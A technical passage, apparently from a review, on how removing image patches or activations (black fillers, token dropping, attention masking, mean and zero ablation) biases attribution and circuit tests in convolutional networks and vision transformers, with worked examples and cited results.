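Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a telling sign that the pattern of squares does some of the damage. They scored ResNet-50 by its average accuracy as more and more patches disappeared:

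| Method | Random patches first | Most salient patches first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |

In one study, covering random patches with black or grey squares reduced accuracy more than covering the most important ones. The opposite should happen if accuracy falls only because information is missing. Important patches tend to be next to each other and form a blob, whereas random patches form a maze. With layer masking, a method from the same study that hides the squares from the network, removing the most important patches hurt more, as expected.

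Missingness bias also affects attribution maps. LIME, a common attribution method, switches parts of an image on and off at random and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight baseline colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full, and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, rankings from two different colours agreed barely more than random rankings would. ViT-S with dropped tokens had no baseline colour to vary, so its rankings agreed perfectly, but this doesn't show that its maps were right.

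A second, more informative test compared four rankings by removing the top-ranked patches in each: the model's own LIME ranking, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the model's own ranking changed them fastest and the copy's came second. For each model, the ranking and the test used the same removal method, so this match alone can't explain why only the ViT's ranking beat chance.

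### How a vision transformer drops a token

Suppose a zebra covers 60 of the 196 patches in a photograph. Jain and colleagues' procedure would be:

1. Cut the image into 196 patches and turn each into a vector, as usual.
2. Add each patch's position vector, so that the token for the 57th patch is marked as the 57th.
3. Delete the 60 zebra tokens.
4. Pass the other 136 tokens and the class token through the layers.

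The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because deleting the patches first and then numbering the rest from 1 to 136 would put most of the background in the wrong place.

The layers can process the shorter list because they don't require exactly 196 patches. Attention takes a weighted average over however many tokens there are, and the MLP processes each token separately. By contrast, a 3-by-3 convolutional filter always multiplies nine values by nine weights, so at the edge of a hole the experimenter has to supply the missing values.

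Layer masking partly avoids the need for a baseline when removing patches from a convolutional network's input. Before each convolution, Balasubramanian and Feizi fill a thin border inside the masked region with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that the filter doesn't detect a sharp edge. They pass the mask along with the activations and clear the masked region again at the next layer. The border values are still a baseline, though they come from the surrounding image.

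Dropping patches also has a limitation, because it can only remove whole patches. A zebra's outline doesn't follow a 16-pixel grid, and Jain and colleagues drop any token whose patch overlaps the region to be removed, so removing the zebra also removes some background.

Attention masking is a variant that leaves every token in the computation but stops other tokens from taking anything from the masked ones. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, write it as

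A = softmax((QKᵀ − (1 − S)·∞) / √h)

where QKᵀ holds the raw attention scores between all pairs of tokens, h is the length of the vectors compared, and S is 1 in the columns of visible tokens and 0 in those of masked ones. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero. If every layer uses the mask and the classifier reads only the class token, the output is the same as with dropping. Covert and colleagues prefer masking for a practical reason: images with different numbers of missing patches can go through the model in one batch.

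### How much of the gain comes from the transformer

In their main comparison, Jain and colleagues change both the network and the method of removal. In an appendix, they separate the two effects by running ViT-S with blacked-out pixels. This alone reduced the bias a lot compared with the ResNet on all three of their measures (the spread of predicted classes, the rate of changed answers and the relatedness of the new answers). Dropping tokens reduced it further. Much of the difference in the main comparison therefore comes from the transformer's tolerance of black squares, and the rest comes from token dropping.

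Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2023) argue in *VISION DIFFMASK* that a vision transformer has never learned to ignore black patches and processes them as another source of information. They instead replace masked patches with a vector learned from data and shared by all images. But they train this vector to help the masked image reproduce the original prediction, so it isn't neutral.

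Covering patches remains common even where removing them is possible. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), which tests attribution maps for vision transformers, sets patches to zero one at a time. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), on vision-language models, blurs regions and runs the altered image through the encoder again.

### Training on images with holes

If masked images cause problems because they are out-of-distribution, training on masked images should fix this. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half the patches removed at random. The ResNet became much more stable, and its own LIME ranking now beat the other three. ViT-S with dropped tokens behaved much as before, so they concluded that vision transformers don't need retraining.

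Covert and colleagues reached a different conclusion after removing random patches from images given to ViT-Base classifiers and measuring how far the whole set of class probabilities moved from the full-image prediction. Without extra training, most removal methods stayed close to that prediction when under 25% of patches were missing, but all of them, including attention masking, drifted away as more were removed. Fine-tuning on masked images reduced the drift considerably. Because the same patches were missing before and after fine-tuning, the part of the drift that disappeared must have come from how the original model handled partial images, not from lost information.

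The two results are compatible because Jain and colleagues counted changes in the top class, which can stay the same while the probabilities shift substantially. A faithfulness score based on logit differences is closer to Covert and colleagues' measure, so their warning is more relevant to circuits.

They also found that fine-tuning with zeroed patches worked about as well as fine-tuning with attention masking. Once a model has learned what a blank means, the choice of blank matters little. In theory, the ideal fine-tuned model outputs

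g(visible patches) = E[f(full image) | visible patches]

which is the original model's average prediction over all the images that could fit the visible part. "Absent" then has a definite meaning, though one that depends on the photographs used for training.

Fine-tuning changes the network, which may be tolerable for an attribution map. It is a serious problem for a circuit test, because the test is meant to find out which components the original model uses, and fine-tuning may change them.

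Training a model on partly covered images doesn't remove every clue to what was covered either. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet trained with grey rectangles over parts of its images. It handled grey squares well but could still use the outline of a mask. For example, a grey shape like a pair of sunglasses suggests sunglasses. To measure this effect, they cut each object-shaped mask into four and moved the pieces to opposite corners, which keeps the covered area the same but destroys the outline.

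Dropping tokens avoids adding a coloured cover to the image, but the position vectors of the remaining tokens still reveal the shape of the removed area. Covert and colleagues saw signs of this when they retrained classifiers on images without the patches ranked most important. Accuracy fell less than expected for their own method's rankings, but when they retrained without position vectors, those rankings gave the fastest fall when few patches were deleted. A network trained only on complete images may not have learned to use the positions of missing patches, so the effect is best established for networks trained with masks.

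### The baseline inside attention

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) drops one token at a time and records the fall in confidence, to find out whether a classifier relies on the object or on things like watermarks. It argues that the shortened input stays within the model's "natural input space", which is plausible with 195 of 196 patches left but doesn't follow for an image that has lost half of them. Removing single tokens will also miss evidence that several patches share. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) discards tokens until a "polyp" prediction flips, also arguing that this avoids missingness bias.

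A little arithmetic shows that the baseline hasn't gone away. Take one attention head and one receiving token. Let aⱼ be the attention weight on token j and vⱼ the vector that token j supplies, so that the head's output is the sum of aⱼvⱼ over all tokens. The weights always sum to 1. If only the tokens in a set K remain, the softmax scales up their weights to fill the gap:

output after dropping = (Σ aⱼvⱼ over K) / (Σ aⱼ over K)

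When patches are removed, each attention head outputs the weighted average of what the remaining tokens supply. The head would give the same output if all the tokens were still there and each removed one supplied that average. Removing a zebra therefore gives everything else in the image more weight. If the zebra had 60% of a head's attention, the grass and sky now count 2.5 times as much. The equivalence is exact in the first layer, but in later layers the remaining tokens and the attention weights have already changed.

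The rescaling depends on where the mask is applied. If the experimenter sets attention weights to zero after the softmax, the other weights keep their values, and each masked token in effect supplies a vector of zeros, which is a form of zero ablation. Covert and colleagues included this version among their untuned methods. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) masks tokens by zeroing their columns in the attention matrices, which is equivalent unless the rows are rescaled afterwards.

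Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAR*, measured how attention shifts when image tokens are removed from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. They removed tokens to make the model faster, not to interpret it. When they kept about 10% of the image tokens, the share of attention that the text gave to the image in the middle layers fell to 51–64% of its normal level, whichever tokens they kept. They then added log(N/k) to the attention scores of the remaining image tokens, where N is the original number and k the number kept. This multiplies each token's weight by N/k before the softmax normalises it. The correction brought the image's share closer to normal and raised the accuracy of existing pruning methods at locating objects by up to 24 percentage points. Since it restores no missing tokens, the accuracy it recovered must have been lost through the shift in attention. An experimenter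 who removes the zebra's tokens from such a model will therefore mix two effects, the missing zebra and the greater weight on the text. How large the second effect is when only a few tokens are removed is an open question.

The shorter sequence may also cause problems, because a standard vision transformer is always trained with the same number of patches. The drift Covert and colleagues reported is consistent with this, but they didn't separate the effect of length from those of the changed attention weights or the unfamiliar gaps, so the concern remains unconfirmed.

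The effect of removing tokens also depends on the layer where they are removed. In *Later Is Better*, Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026) removed or merged a fixed number of tokens at a single layer of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, and measured the change in its output scores. For all five token-reduction methods and every type of image corruption they tested, reducing tokens at early layers changed the scores more than six times as much as reducing them at late layers. They attribute this to later layers amplifying an early disturbance.

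Removing tokens late can have little effect even when their information matters, because other tokens may already have copied it. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) give evidence of such copying in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*. They used the true outlines of birds on misleading backgrounds to mask the background either at the input or in the final features. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 97.2% with early masking and 84.0% with late masking. Removing all of an object's information therefore requires dropping its tokens before the first attention layer, where removal also disturbs the model most.

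### A challenge from medical images

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, question whether changing the attention mechanism is worth the effort. In their example, a vision transformer correctly detects a brain tumour, but its prediction changes to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible. To correct this, they keep the network unchanged and fit a separate linear correction to its output scores for each fraction of the image masked.

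They measure the bias as the divergence between the classes predicted for masked images and those predicted for clean ones. On one of their three medical image datasets, the divergence was 0.170 with black patches, 0.150 with attention masking, 0.097 with the dataset's mean colour and 0.009 with the linear correction. Attention masking reduced the bias only slightly compared with black patches, which is evidence against the idea that removing tokens removes the bias.

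The measure is questionable, though, because a model that can't see the tumour should answer "healthy" more often, and the score counts this as bias. Sridhar and colleagues reply that the shift persists when they avoid masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely, so at least some of it is an artefact. Their correction also wouldn't fix a circuit test, because it adjusts only the final scores, not the activations inside the network.

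### Dropped tokens in a patching experiment

Removing the zebra's tokens from a run leaves no activations at those positions to copy into another run.

Attention masking keeps the masked tokens in the computation, but Covert and colleagues' version doesn't solve the problem, because each masked token still carries its own patch in its residual stream. Masking only hides the token from the other tokens, so copying its activations into another run would reintroduce the zebra.

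An experimenter can still copy the activations of the class token and the background patches. This tests what those positions took from the zebra, but not the processing at the zebra's own positions. Dropping patches is also too coarse for many circuits because it removes a position from every component at once, while a circuit may include one head at that position and exclude another. Masking the position in a single head is more precise, and the baseline is then the rescaled average derived above.

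Dropping tokens also can't provide the continuous path that integrated gradients needs, because a token is either present or absent. Jain and colleagues had the same problem with a method that learns a mask by gradient descent. The method needs mask values between 0 and 1, so they could use it only with blacked-out pixels on the ResNet.

Dropping all 196 patches leaves only the class token, which starts out the same for every image, so the model gives the same scores each time. An experimenter could use these scores as the reference point for an empty image. However, ordinary training does not make them equal across classes, so the model may still score "zebra" higher than "horse" with no image at all.

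## How much information a baseline removes and how unnatural it makes the image

Researchers check attribution maps much as they check circuits, by setting part of the input to a baseline and recording how the output changes. The usual checks, the deletion test and the insertion test, each need their own baseline. The evidence on how that baseline affects the results comes from altering the pixels given to image classifiers rather than the classifiers' activations.

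### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, the experimenter ranks the pixels by attribution, replaces them with the baseline in order from highest to lowest, and records the model's score for the class at each step. An insertion test starts from the baseline image and restores the real pixels in the same order.

deletion = average over k of f(image with its top k pixels at the baseline)

insertion = average over k of f(baseline with the image's top k pixels restored)

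A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Suppose a zebra photo has four patches, and removing them one by one in one map's order changes the "zebra" probability from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The deletion score is the average of these five values, 0.32. If another map's order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, its score is 0.54, which is worse.

If insertion and deletion use the same baseline, restoring only the most important 10% of pixels produces the same image as deleting the least important 90%. Insertion therefore gives the same score as deleting the least important pixels first. But many experimenters use a different baseline for each. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows a convention from RISE, an older attribution method, and uses zeros for deletion and a blurred image for insertion.

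A circuit test resembles an early point on an insertion curve, because a small part of the model keeps its real values and everything else is set to the baseline. Problems with insertion may therefore also affect circuit tests.

### Eleven baselines and the rankings they produce

One group of researchers ran both tests on more than 20,000 attribution maps from 15 methods, using a ResNet50 and a vision transformer. They tried 11 baselines, which fall into four groups:

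- **Constant colours:** zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean or median colour, or the photograph's own mean colour.
- **Noise:** random values from a uniform or a normal distribution.
- **Shuffled pixels:** the photograph's own pixels, rearranged across the whole image or within a small area.
- **Scrambled frequencies:** a Fourier transform describes the image as a sum of waves, and the baseline shuffles either their strengths or their positions.

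On the ResNet50, the deletion rankings changed with the baseline, so an experimenter could make a different method look best by changing the baseline. The insertion rankings looked much more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were out-of-distribution for the model, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly natural ones. This fits how the tests work, since a deletion curve is highest at the start, when the photograph is nearly intact, while an insertion curve starts from pure baseline. The researchers concluded that insertion mainly measures how the model handles out-of-distribution images. If so, the stable rankings may only show that the model handles different kinds of these images in similar ways.

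On the vision transformer, tested with nine baselines and 6,000 maps, deletion was just as unreliable as on the ResNet50, and insertion was less stable.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared fillers on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. These are their deletion scores for a random ranking and for the two best attribution methods:

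| Filler | Random ranking | Gradient attention rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Scan's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The test barely separates the best methods from chance when the filler is black, but the gap is 0.176 with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the small gaps to out-of-distribution artefacts from fixed values and recommend attention masking. But filling with the scan's darkest value, which is also a constant, gives a gap of 0.153. Their "black" was ten standard deviations below the mean, darker than anything in the test scans, so the small gap may be due more to the extreme value than to the lack of variation. The two best methods also swap ranks depending on the filler, but the differences are well within the confidence intervals.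 The study used 116 test scans and a model with 57% accuracy on three classes.

### Measuring removal and naturalness

The researchers who compared the 11 baselines wanted a baseline to remove information without making the image too unnatural. They measured these two properties separately.

Removal was measured by how far the model's logit for the original class fell as the baseline replaced the photograph. Naturalness was measured by the distance between the altered image and the nearest training image in the model's feature space, meaning the activations just before the final classification layer. A large distance means that the altered image is out-of-distribution for that model, even if it looks ordinary to people.

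None of the 11 baselines did well on both measures. The more information a baseline removed, the farther the images were from the training data. Some baselines also weren't neutral, since the ResNet50 sometimes predicted a class with high confidence when given an image consisting only of the baseline.

Part of this trade-off may come from measuring removal by the drop in the logit, because a strange image can lower the logit even if the information is still there. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of each ImageNet photograph's pixels with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5%, while new ResNet-50s trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network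 couldn't use it.

The mean colour appeared to remove almost all the information when measured by the original network's output, but fairly little when measured by the retrained networks. The logit can fall because a baseline removes information or because it confuses the model, so a baseline that mostly confuses the model would appear to remove a lot of information and would also look unnatural. Logit measurements would therefore show a trade-off between removing information and keeping images natural, even if removing information didn't require unnatural images.

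### The best map for a linear model

The same researchers also argued mathematically that no attribution method can be best for every baseline. They used a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, where each pixel xᵢ has a weight wᵢ.

Setting pixel i to zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ. The deletion score is lowest if the pixels with the largest wᵢxᵢ are removed first. Integrated gradients with a black baseline, gradient times input, RISE and single-pixel occlusion all rank pixels in this order. Adding uniform noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the pixel's value. The researchers conclude that the plain gradient (saliency) and SmoothGrad, which both rank pixels by wᵢ, are then the best methods.

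The linear model f(x) = w·x + b with w = (3, 1) and b = 0 outputs 1.5 for the two-pixel image x = (0.2, 0.9). Setting the pixels to zero one at a time changes the output by 0.6 and 0.9, so pixel 2 matters more with this baseline. Adding noise to them one at a time changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so pixel 1 matters more with noise.

The order flips if we compare the sizes of the changes, but the deletion score also depends on their direction. The noise has a positive average, so it raises the output of this model. Adding up the average outputs after each removal, as the researchers' definition does, gives:

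| Order of removal | Set to zero | Noise added | Noise subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 first | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 | 3.0 + 3.5 = 6.5 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Pixel 2 first | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | 2.0 + 3.5 = 5.5 | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

Lower is better, so with added noise the best order starts with pixel 2, which has the smaller weight. This is the opposite of the order given by saliency and by the researchers' proposition. Their result holds if the noise lowers pixel values, as in the last column, or if the score counts the size of each change but not its sign. Their proof for the zero baseline also drops a minus sign, but its conclusion is correct. Neither error undermines the broader claim that the best ranking depends on the baseline.

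The noise proposition also doesn't match their experiments, where noise replaced the pixels instead of being added to them. In a linear model, replacing pixel i with a value bᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), so the best deletion order ranks pixels by that quantity. This is exactly the integrated gradients attribution with b as the baseline image, so a deletion test on a linear model always gives the best score to the integrated gradients map that uses the same baseline. Uniform noise averages 0.5, so when it is the filler, integrated gradients with a mid-grey baseline scores best. Sturmfels and colleagues suspected a similar effect when blurred baselines did well in a test that removed pixels by blurring them.

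### An image that gives the model no features

A blank colour may carry information that a model uses, so the researchers used the model to build a baseline. They searched for an image whose features just before the final layer are all zero. The final layer multiplies the features by its weights and adds a bias for each class, so zero features leave only the biases.

To make the image look less artificial, they described it by its Fourier waves. They fixed the strength of each wave at its average over the dataset and let the optimiser change only the positions:

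φ* = argmin ‖h(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))‖²

Here r is the list of the waves' fixed strengths, φ is the list of their positions (phases), F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, and h gives the model's features for that image.

This baseline balanced removing information and keeping the image natural better than the others did. The test favours it, though, because both measures depend on the features that the method sets to zero. With zero features, the logits can't carry information about the photograph. The researchers point out that the distance to the nearest training image is also no larger than the length of the shortest training feature vector. A result from a measure that doesn't use these features would be stronger evidence.

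The optimisation is non-convex, so it may stop before finding the best image. It also produces a different image for each model, and the researchers' nine examples varied a lot with the architecture, training data and data augmentation. Scores for different models therefore use different baselines. In a standard vision transformer, a normalisation step sets the scale of the class token just before the classifier, so features of exactly zero are usually impossible.

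For a circuit test, the larger problem is that the method only controls the last set of features. Earlier attention heads and MLP blocks could still respond strongly to the image if their effects cancel before the end, so their activations wouldn't necessarily represent absence.

The zero-feature image also differs from Tan's maximum-entropy baseline, which makes all classes equally likely. If the final layer's biases are unequal, the zero-feature image still makes some classes more likely than others.

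### Combining the two tests

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tried to make benchmark rankings agree without needing a perfect baseline. They first scored each filler, the content that replaces removed regions, by removing random regions of a photograph, a few more at a time, and averaging the model's probability for the original class. They treated a high average as a sign that the altered image was still usable input for the model.

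One study compared five fillers: the dataset's mean colour, pieces of a random training photograph, colours sampled from the same image, a simple inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels, and a diffusion model that generates plausible content. The diffusion model scored highest on two versions of ResNet50. Pieces of other photographs were natural individually but scored low because their content conflicted with what was left of the original. The mean colour scored low on a standard ResNet50 but much higher on one trained with heavy data augmentation, so a filler's score also depends on the model.

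In a vision transformer, removing patches with the diffusion model gave results close to those from dropping their tokens, both in the output and in the hidden features of the remaining tokens. Because the two methods are very different, this agreement is some evidence that neither disrupts the transformer much beyond removing the patches' information.

Blücher and colleagues prefer fillers that cause a small fall in the original class's probability, but the researchers who tested 11 baselines count a large fall in the logit as successful removal. Both views make sense for different amounts of covering, because a good baseline should have little effect when it covers an unimportant part of the image but leave no trace of the object when it covers the whole image. An average over random coverings doesn't show whether a filler does both. A diffusion model can also score well by painting back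 the evidence it was supposed to remove, such as the snow behind a husky.

The combined score rests on a simple observation about a random ranking. Let R be its average probability for the original class. If the experimenter deletes the most important pixels first, a good map should score below R, but by no more than R, since a probability can't be negative. If the experimenter deletes the least important first, a good map should score above R, by at most 1 − R. A harsh filler with R = 0.1 leaves a range of only 0.1 for the first kind of test and 0.9 for the second. Adding the two improvements gives

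(R − most important first) + (least important first − R) = least important first − most important first

R cancels out, and the maximum is always 1. Blücher and colleagues call this the symmetric relevance gain. When both parts use the same filler, it equals the insertion score minus the deletion score.

The test used 100 ImageNet photographs and 40 set-ups, made from five fillers, four region sizes and two ResNet50s. Each set-up ranked six attribution methods and a random map. Deleting the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings across the set-ups, and deleting the least important first produced 23. The combined score produced seven, which differed only in the order of neighbouring and low-ranked methods. With the combined score, the variance of one method's score across the set-ups fell from at least 0.011 to 0.0005.

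But the cancellation removes only the filler's effect on a random ranking. In the linear model, the best order under the combined score is still wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), which depends on the filler b. Blücher and colleagues saw a similar effect in a ResNet50. They computed Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of other regions and also need a filler. The Shapley values scored 0.47 when the map and the test used the same simple inpainting, and 0.40 when the map used the mean colour instead. The mismatched version still beat every other kind of method they tried, so the result didn't depend on the filler alone.

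The researchers who compared 11 baselines also repeated the test with ten baselines, 12 attribution methods and 14,000 maps from a ResNet50. The rankings still changed with the baseline, and the researchers judged the combined score to be as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues found more agreement because the fillers in that study remove too little information. This explanation doesn't fit all five fillers, since filling with pieces of other photographs made the model's confidence fall steeply. Some of the difference may also arise because rankings of 12 methods can disagree in far more ways than rankings of seven entries.

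Møller and colleagues found more stability with insertion minus deletion on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network:

| Filler | Their own method | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |

The order is the same in every row, but that is easy to achieve with only three methods and large gaps between them. The top method also learned to produce its maps by training on all three fillers. Even so, its lead over integrated gradients shrinks from 0.291 with noise to 0.101 with blur, so two methods of more similar quality could easily change order when the filler changes. Work on vision transformers now also commonly uses the difference between insertion and deletion as its main score, as in *Learn to Rank* (2026).

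### Retraining the model on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the problem of unnatural images by making the altered images normal for the network. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels, say 30% of them, with the mean colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
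4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better map.

In a test of retraining on artificial data, only four of the 16 features were informative, and the useless ones were ranked as most important and removed first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly anyway, which made this worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until the 12 useless features were gone.

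On three sets of photographs, the basic methods, including integrated gradients with a black baseline, did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine gradients from several noisy copies of an image did much better.

The test takes a lot of computation, since the experiments required 540 modified datasets. It can also miss important pixels if other pixels hold the same information, because the retrained network can learn to use those instead. Retraining is as unsuitable for circuit tests as fine-tuning on masked images, because the retrained network isn't the one that produced the maps.

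Retraining also lets the network learn from the shape of the removed area. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reports training a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. The masks held almost as much information about the class as the altered images did. The proposed remedy, ROAD, fills each gap with noisy values interpolated from its surroundings, which makes the mask hard to detect. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this interpolation relies on properties of images and doesn't carry over to other kinds of data.

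Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another weakness by blurring the attribution maps before the test. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, although some of the differences were small. Blurring a map can't add information about the model, so it shouldn't make the map a better explanation.

They trace this to the shape of the removed area. On a set of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 70.99% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28.15% when one random rectangle of the same total area was removed. Neither choice used any knowledge of the model. A blurred map removes more connected areas, and so removes information that neighbouring pixels would otherwise preserve. Without retraining, Balasubramanian and Feizi had found the opposite, that removing scattered squares did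 more harm than removing connected ones. The reversal supports their view that scattered squares mostly confuse a network rather than deprive it of information.

Retraining can also be done without deleting large parts of the image. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) trains a network on images with one patch deleted, then deletes each patch in turn and checks whether patches with higher attributions cause larger drops in output. The choice of patch to delete doesn't depend on the image, so the mask carries no information about the class. The results were consistent across different baseline images, probably because the network had learned to treat each filler as missing data. But like dropping single tokens, the test can miss evidence that patches share. Integrated gradients could beat several other families of methods in this test, although it had done no better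 than chance in ROAR. Retraining therefore doesn't settle which attribution maps are best, because the answer still depends on how many pixels the experimenter removes and in what pattern.

Researchers can check a faithfulness test by applying it to attribution methods whose correct ranking they already know. *F-Fidelity* (2024) starts with one attribution method and makes progressively worse versions by adding controlled amounts of random disturbance. A sound test should rank these versions from least to most disturbed. The paper's own test, which aims to be robust to out-of-distribution inputs, recovered this order better than existing tests did on images, text and time series. The comparison assumes that the original attribution maps were good enough for random changes to make them worse.

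## Replacing internal activations with zeros, averages or fitted constants

In a circuit test, the experimenter alters activations instead of pixels, most simply by giving a component the same output on every image. This constant can be zero, the component's average output, or a value fitted to change the model's predictions as little as possible. None of these carries information about the current image, but they can give very different results because later layers still respond to the value they receive.

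### Why zero isn't neutral

Replacing a component's output with zero has the same effect on the residual stream as deleting the component. Zero is not a neutral baseline, because the later layers learned their weights with the component in place and its average output is rarely zero.

Suppose an attention head adds 12 along one direction of the residual stream for zebras and 8 for horses, and a later neuron computes ReLU(a − 7) from that value. The neuron outputs 5 for zebras and 1 for horses. If the experimenter replaces the head's output with its average, 10, the neuron outputs 3 for both animals. This removes the difference but keeps the neuron within its usual range. Replacing the head's output with zero makes the neuron output 0 for both, which is below its normal output for either animal. The head distinguishes the animals by a difference of 4, but zeroing changes its output by 8 or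 12. Any damage from this larger shift makes the head look more important.

Layer normalisation causes a second problem. A vision transformer rescales each token's vector before each block and usually once more before the output. Gandelsman and colleagues give the formula for CLIP:

LN(x) = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the numbers in the token's vector x, γ and β are learned, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Removing one component changes σ, which rescales the contributions of all the others. For example, suppose one head contributes (3, −3, 0, 0) to a four-number stream and everything else contributes (0, 0, 1, −1). The standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24, so the 1 from the other components becomes 0.45 after normalisation (ignoring γ and β). Setting the head's output to zero lowers the standard deviation to 0.71, so the same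 1 becomes 1.41, more than three times as large. Mean ablation would change nothing if the head's output were the same for every image.

Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, measured how much this matters in real vision models. They studied register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that belong to no part of the image and collect information about the image as a whole. The models were small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, two vision transformers trained without labels, each with four registers. The researchers overwrote the registers after every layer, either with zeros or with averages for that layer over 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They then tested how well simple classifiers could use the model's output to name the image's class and to label each patch (segmentation):

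| Registers | DINOv2, class accuracy | DINOv2, segmentation | DINOv3, class accuracy | DINOv3, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3% | 71.3% | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 61.7% | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| Averages | 67.0% | 71.6% | 62.1% | 78.6% |

Replacing the registers with averages, matched noise or registers from other images kept the scores within about one point of the originals, although zeroing them suggests that they are vital. The same pattern appeared in models four times as large. Performance on these tasks therefore depends on having something register-like in those positions, but hardly on what the registers hold for a particular image, even though the researchers could read class information from individual registers.

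The damage from zeros also spreads. In the last layer of DINOv3, zeroing changed the attention patterns by 0.177 on a standard measure of divergence, while averaging changed them by 0.001. The image patches' final features had a cosine similarity of 0.584 with the originals after zeroing and 0.999 after averaging, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Parodi and colleagues take the figures for averages as evidence that the replacement altered the model's internal state. That is fair for DINOv2, where the similarity was 0.959, but the features in DINOv3 hardly changed.

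Zeroing activations doesn't always hurt performance. Zeroing four random image patches lowered the small models' class accuracy by at most one point, and zeroing the class token in DINOv3 left segmentation unchanged. The damage depends on how far zero is from the component's usual output and how strongly later layers use that output.

Parodi and colleagues also replaced the class token with its average, and accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as with zeros. They conclude that the class token's content is specific to each image. That is surely right, but this test would give 0.1% in any model, because the classifier reads the class token after the last layer, where they had overwritten it with the same vector for every image. The classifier therefore had to give the same answer each time. A circuit test has the same problem if it overwrites the output that the score depends on.

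Zero is a more natural value in many convolutional networks, where a channel outputs exactly zero after a ReLU whenever its pattern is absent. An attention head's output is a weighted average, which is almost never exactly zero. Zero would also be a fair baseline in a network trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. But retraining a model with dropout changes the model, as does fine-tuning it on masked images. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add that dropout favors spreading the same computation over many components, which makes a circuit harder to isolate.

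### What an average keeps

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation a(x) with its average over a set of images D:

ā = (1/|D|) Σ a(x′), summed over the images x′ in D

The replacement removes the difference a(x) − ā and keeps everything that is constant across D. The choice of D therefore determines what counts as absent. Suppose a head outputs 10 for zebras and 0 for everything else, and the experimenter ablates it on a zebra photograph:

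| Images in the average | Constant | Zebra signal left |
|---|---|---|
| Zebras only | 10 | All of it |
| Half zebras, half horses | 5 | Half |
| ImageNet, with 1,000 equally common classes | 0.01 | Almost none |
| Zebra photographs with the zebra painted out | 0 | None |

If a head detects zebras, replacing its output with its average over zebra photographs makes it look irrelevant to recognising them, because the average still signals a zebra. Averaging over photographs with the zebras painted out removes that signal completely, but many of these photographs still show dry grassland. If another head detects grass and the model uses grass as evidence for zebras, that head's average still signals grass, so ablating it has little effect. An average over ImageNet would remove most of the grass signal too. A circuit that omits the grass head can therefore score well when tested with averages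 over painted-out images, but might fail with ImageNet averages.

The number of images seems to matter much less. Parodi and colleagues varied it from 100 to 5,000 and accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points, although all the images came from ImageNet.

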